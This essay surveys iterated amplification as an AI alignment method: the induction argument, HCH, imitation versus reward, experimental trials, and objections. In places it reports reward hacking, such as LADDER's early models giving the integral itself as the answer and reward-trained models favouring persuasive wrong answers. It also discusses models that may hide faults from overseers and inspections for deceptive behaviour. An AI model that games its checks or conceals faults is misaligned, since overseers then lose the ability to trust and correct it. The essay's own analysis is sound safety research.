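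Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that amplification is grounded too, because at some point the person has no model left to consult. Steiner agreed that this is true when collecting training data, but replied that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play random moves, and that amplification has no equivalent signal.

Judging by the permutation task, both have a point. Lookups did ground the training, as Gurkenglas suggested, and they provably determine every answer, but the proof assumes that H splits every question correctly. The result of a game, by contrast, is evidence about the whole game, however badly the players reasoned.

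### Preserving the overseer's aims

The case for iterated amplification as a safety method is an argument by induction. Here, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what the overseer wants. The argument assumes that H is aligned. If distillation preserves alignment, the first model trained on H's answers is aligned. If amplification also preserves alignment, H working with copies of that model is aligned, and so is the next model trained on their answers. Both steps must preserve alignment in every round, because each later model trains on answers that the previous one helped to write.

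Some forms of amplification fail this condition. Christiano writes that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter named Ofer explained that tree search maximises whatever measure it is given, and that optimising an imperfect measure hard enough produces results people did not want. For example, a search for the transit design with the highest predicted ridership would favour designs that exploit flaws in the prediction.

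In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano suggests that letting a policy "think longer" might do better. If the policy already wants to be aligned, in some sense, more thought could make it both smarter and more aligned. This is plausible for a well-meaning person given more time and help. The essay presents it as a possibility to study and gives no evidence that it holds for a trained model.

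Distillation can fail even if the amplified answers are perfect, since a model that matches them on training questions may behave differently elsewhere. Ofer thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the scheme. The 2018 experiments don't test either condition, because they measured only whether X's answers were correct, and a model that finds paths through a graph has essentially no aims.

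In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would reach the fixed point M = Amp(M), which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH behaves like an enormous tree of people, each of whom can pass subquestions to the people below.

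In Hubinger's terms, outer alignment concerns whether the training target is good, which here means whether such a tree of people would do what we want. He is fairly hopeful because the tree contains only people, whom the designers can choose and instruct, though he grants that they could follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model whose objective is to match the target. To check this, the version he analyses has Amp(M) inspect M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the target changes.

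Even a perfectly aligned tree might not be very capable. Hubinger's condition for capability is that the people who provide the training data can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. If the important problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a model that imitates the tree perfectly won't solve them either.

### Imitation or reward

So far, X has learned by imitating the amplified system's answers. The amplified system can instead score X's answers, and X can train by reinforcement learning to raise its score. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspect that many important applications will need a learned reward. A score lets X find answers that the overseer can recognise as good but could not have produced. Scoring may also suit tasks that are hard to put into words. Hubinger expects imitation of human language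 to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control.

A reward also brings back the problem of the imperfect verifier. Suppose the overseer's own answer to a question is worth 7 out of 10. X could give an answer worth 9, which the overseer would score at 9, or a persuasive answer worth only 2, which the overseer would score at 10. Training X to imitate the overseer produces the answer worth 7, while training it on the overseer's score produces the one worth 2. If the overseer had enough help to see through the persuasive answer and score it at 3, training on the score would produce the answer worth 9.

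So a reward can do better than imitation or much worse, depending on whether the copies of X help H notice bad answers. Those copies come from the same model whose answers H is scoring, so they may miss the mistakes that X makes when answering.

Training with a reward also makes the fixed point harder to reason about. With perfect imitation, the fixed point is a tree of people, and we can at least ask how people would behave in it. With a reward, each person consults models trained to produce whatever wins approval, so knowing how the people behave is not enough to predict the tree's answer.

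## Amplification tried on language models, and the objections to it

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification involved neither people nor language models. Later trials used people, language models or both, but each kept only some of the method's four main parts: splitting the task, human coordination, distillation and repetition.

### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied the idea of amplification to summarizing books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A person normally has to read a whole book to judge a summary of it. Splitting the task into parts avoids this, and they estimate that collecting the data without splitting the task would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

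A fixed algorithm cuts the book into passages, and a GPT-3 model summarises each one. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, the model summarises the result, and these two steps repeat until one summary remains. At each level the model is also given earlier summaries from that level, which provide some context from earlier in the story.

People wrote example summaries for the summariser to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries. A reward model was trained on these comparisons, and the summariser was trained by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Someone judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries it was based on, so the summariser's earlier work helped people supervise its later work. But people did not choose how the book was split.

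For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but their average was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Training on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them worked about as well as training on summaries at every level.

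The trial did not include distillation, because the model still worked through the whole tree for each new book. To summarise a book in one step, a model would have had to fit the whole text in its context, and this version of GPT-3 could fit only 2,048 tokens. Many current models can fit a whole novel, so that obstacle has largely gone.

### Splitting questions among people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could split tasks and coordinate the work, mostly without training a model. In its first experiments, participants divided a task, passed the parts to others and combined the results. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of answers because interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of subtasks, and because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

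In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it, one honest and the other meant to mislead. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to pick the honest answer and could ask up to six follow-up questions. Each follow-up also got two competing answers, which went to another judge under the same rules. Quotes from the review were always genuine.

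Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees also remained large. One had 42 subquestions and 22 participants, ran for over two months, and never reached a final answer.

A smaller experiment by Ought (2020) used claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. Experts supported each claim with subclaims and quotes, and others added quotes as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. They accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance.

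However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and under a different rule, nine false claims passed. The experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it gives little reason to rely on them to do so.

Ought also trained GPT-2 to split questions into subquestions. Its system, which ran web searches for the subquestions, answered about 30% of a set of multi-step questions correctly. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

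### Practising on simpler problems

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B write simpler variants of ten integration problems, then simpler variants of those, about 500 for each original. They then used GRPO to train the model on the variants, with a program checking its answers by numerical integration. Accuracy on 100 other problems rose from 1% to 82%. They had chosen problems that GPT-4o could solve and the untrained Llama model could not.

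Training on only the ten original problems never got above 3%. But this compares ten problems with about 5,000, so it does not separate the benefit of easier problems from that of more problems.

A variant also isn't a subquestion. One example in the paper starts with the first integral below and offers the second as an easier variant:

```
∫ (x² + 1) / (x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx
∫ x² / (x⁴ + 1) dx
```

The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the integrand reduces to 1/(x² + 1) and the answer is arctan x. The second integral is harder, and its answer doesn't help solve the first. The model trains on related problems and then has to solve the original without help, much as the Lean prover trained on statements of graded difficulty.

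LADDER also depends on an outside reward, which comes from a checker. Early models exploited the checker by giving the integral itself as the answer, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such responses.

They then tried a 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, where its score rose from 50% to 73%. Further training on variants of the problems it had missed raised the score to 90%. In this further training, a problem counted as solved if the model gave a correct answer at any point in 100 training steps, so the 90% is not comparable with a single-answer score.

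### Putting longer reasoning back into the model

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to distilling a split task. One model breaks a problem into subquestions, which a second model uses as hints. When the second model's average reward on a problem is low, an extra training term uses the hints to teach it to solve the problem without them. This term is added to reinforcement learning on checked answers, so training still relies on an outside reward.

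*SubSearch* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching documents. It rewards the model both for splitting queries well and for its final answer. The model learns to split queries itself, but still splits them each time it answers.

In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company Deep Cogito says it trained its models with the full loop, which it calls "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Amplification here means using more computation, for example to reason longer, check answers or sample several responses. The company says the method also works where answers are hard to check, but it does not describe anyone splitting questions into smaller ones.

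According to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company's 671-billion-parameter model matched a recent version of DeepSeek-R1 with 60% shorter reasoning. Successful distillation should have this effect, since the model would need less reasoning to reach the same answer. But the announcements compare finished models that differ in many ways, and they include no run without the repeated loop. They also don't explain how the company selects good outputs, so an outside reward may be involved.

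| Trial | What splits the task | Does a person coordinate? | Distillation of the split work | Repetition | What decides which answers are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | A fixed algorithm | Partly, by writing and judging summaries | No | Yes | People's judgements |
| Film-review arguments | People | Yes | No | No | People's judgements of each step |
| Integration problems | Nothing; a model writes simpler variants | No | No | Yes, in reinforcement learning | A numerical checker |
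| Subquestions as hints | A model | No | Yes | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Checked answers |
| Subqueries for search | The model itself | No | No | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Final answers and scores for the splits |
| Cogito models | Nothing described | No | Of longer reasoning, by the company's account | Yes, by the company's account | Not disclosed |

None of these trials combines all four parts without an outside reward.

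### Do reasoning models count?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Whether training them on checked answers counts as iterated amplification depends on which part of Christiano's idea one considers essential.

Christiano's essay on AlphaGo Zero supports a broad reading of amplification. One of its examples is a policy that updates a "cognitive workspace" and runs many times to "think longer" about an issue. A language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning, because each new token depends on the text so far. The reasoning can also include splitting a problem into parts. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* quotes OpenAI's statement that o1 "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones". Christiano also called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his strategy, even though its training used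 the results of games.

The main reason not to count this training as amplification is that its reward comes from an answer key or unit test, which defines the goal instead of a person's way of splitting questions. *o1 a technical primer* notes that o1 improved a lot in fields with something close to ground truth but stagnated on tasks such as creative writing. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* also attributes the recent success of this training partly to the clear rewards in mathematics and code.

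This difference also matters for safety. *o1 is a bad idea* argues that relying more on reinforcement learning brings us closer to a world where developers must specify values exactly to avoid catastrophe. Iterated amplification was meant to avoid the need to write down such a specification.

Reinforcement learning also mostly improves the long reasoning itself, whereas distillation in Christiano's scheme trains a model to answer directly, without the slow procedure. A developer can add distillation later, as Deep Cogito says it does.

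Reasoning models therefore seem closer to expert iteration than to iterated amplification, since the judgment of which answers are better comes from outside the model. The case for calling it iterated amplification would be much stronger if longer reasoning could keep improving a model without an answer key. In the closest experiments, which used majority votes and self-grading instead of an answer key, models improved for a while and then stalled or collapsed.

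### Some tasks may not split into parts

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance.

A person could have avoided that mistake by asking what was happening at the time. Iterated amplification allows such follow-up questions, but the book-splitting algorithm did not. A harder case is a romance that builds through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A person working from those summaries sees no sign of the romance and has no reason to ask about it. Wu and colleagues think learning how to split a book might solve some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

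Ought had similar trouble with much shorter texts. One false claim about a film review was that the film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the characters as "kids" and "brats", while the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review. In many such cases, a false claim seemed more than 60% likely given a short quote but less than 10% likely given the full review. Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals written in the critic's own words, but had not tested either.

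Another possible reply is that the model in training can see the whole text even if the people can't, as X saw the whole permutation in 2018. But if nobody in the tree notices the romance, X trains on summaries that leave it out. Training X with a reward might work better, because X could mention the romance and point to passages for a person to check. But the reward would also encourage X to make weak evidence look convincing.

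These failures come from small trees and a fixed way of splitting books, so they don't show that the tasks are impossible to split. But none of these trials has shown that better splits would be enough.

### Errors may build up

Suppose an answer depends on 32 subanswers, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being correct. The chance that all 32 are correct is 96.8%. If each subanswer is only 99% accurate, that chance falls to 72%. With 1,024 subanswers, about as many as ten rounds of splitting in two would produce, even 99.9% accuracy leaves only a 36% chance that all are correct.

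Later checks can correct many of these errors. If subanswers are 99% accurate and a check finds and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the remaining error rate is 0.1%, and all 32 are correct 96.8% of the time. Taking a majority vote among three independent answers to each subquestion instead would raise that to about 99%, but copies of one model often share their mistakes. The calculation also assumes that every subanswer matters, but a wrong detail in one passage may never appear in the summary of a book.

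The book experiment gives some evidence that errors accumulate from level to level. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than summaries from any of the separate summarising tasks, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. Better training on the lowest level generally improved the level above. But at higher levels the model summarised its own summaries, which changed after each round of training, and this may have made those levels harder to learn.

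Ought's arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and a single rejected step was enough to reject the claim. This rule lets few false claims through but also rejects many true ones. If judges accepted each sound step 81% of the time, independently of the other steps, they would accept only about 41% of the true claims, close to the 42% observed. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also contributed to the rejections.

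In the 2018 toy tasks, answers to easier questions corrected such errors, but the lookups were exact and every question was split into easier ones without mistakes. No one has tested whether errors would be corrected as fast as they arise over many rounds of questions in ordinary language.

### Safe distillation may cost too much

Ofer considered safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme and asked, in the discussion of Christiano's essay, whether anyone had research directions for it. The reply pointed him to Christiano's proposals for improving a model's worst-case behaviour, which are adversarial training (finding inputs that make the model fail and training on them), verification (trying to prove that the model behaves acceptably over a range of inputs), and transparency (examining how the model works internally).

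Ofer accepted that these could help produce aligned models, but doubted that such models could compete with systems built without the same restrictions. A developer who can use any model and training method has more options than one limited to models and methods that people trust to be safe, and he expected the extra options to matter a lot.

In answer to a question from Wei Dai, Ofer estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build an aligned, generally capable AI system by iterated amplification than to build a generally capable system as fast as possible. He gave a 5% chance that the aligned version would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. His estimate was for a narrow version of the scheme, where distillation consists of supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. He said he knew of no strong evidence either way.

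Wei Dai held a similar view because he thought that aiming for both efficiency and safety would probably produce less efficiency than aiming for efficiency alone. But he noted that people such as Christiano were more optimistic, for more detailed reasons, and wondered whether he should defer to them. In 2017, Christiano had estimated a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning agents.

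Wei Dai pointed out that slow progress on safe distillation would not prove that safe and competitive systems are too hard to build, since researchers might instead have chosen the wrong approach or started too early. Ofer thought that iterated amplification might be the most promising approach available and would probably need support from governance.

The trials described here provide little evidence on what is lost by restricting distillation for safety. In its announcements, Deep Cogito reports cheap and effective distillation but doesn't compare ordinary distillation with a version restricted for safety. Measuring the loss would require such a comparison, using the same model and the same amplified answers, with tests of both ability and behaviour on unusual inputs.

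### Greater ability need not preserve a model's aims

The number of games a Go program wins depends on both its capability and whether it has the right aim, so the two are easy to confuse. Alex Mennen (2018) distinguishes them in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. An aligned but weak program plays to win and usually loses, while a capable but misaligned one skilfully steers the game towards something other than winning. Combining tree search with a network that rates positions almost arbitrarily would produce a program of the second kind, and deeper search would make it better at reaching positions that the network wrongly rates highly.

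AlphaGo Zero can make a milder version of this mistake when its network overrates a position, but further play and training correct the rating. In Mennen's account, search improves both ability and alignment, while training the network to imitate the search reduces both somewhat. The program improves because the gains from search exceed these losses. He suggests that iterated amplification can likewise tolerate some damage to the model's aims during distillation, as long as the next round of amplification can repair it.

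Even if each distillation does little damage, faults that the overseer consistently misses can accumulate. As a rough calculation, suppose each distillation gives the model the wrong aim on another 2% of questions, and the next amplification corrects half of all such cases. The affected share levels off at around 4%. If the overseer can't detect the fault at all, it affects about 18% of questions after ten rounds.

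Iterated amplification has no game results to correct the model, so a person has to correct it with help from copies of that same model. If the model has learned to hide a fault, its copies may hide it too.

Ought's 2019 experiments are relevant to part of this problem, because each judge faced an expert who was deliberately trying to mislead them. The judges could also question an honest expert, which a person relying on copies of a misaligned model might not be able to do, but the honest answer still did not reliably win. None of the trials tested whether a model's aims stayed the same through repeated amplification and distillation.
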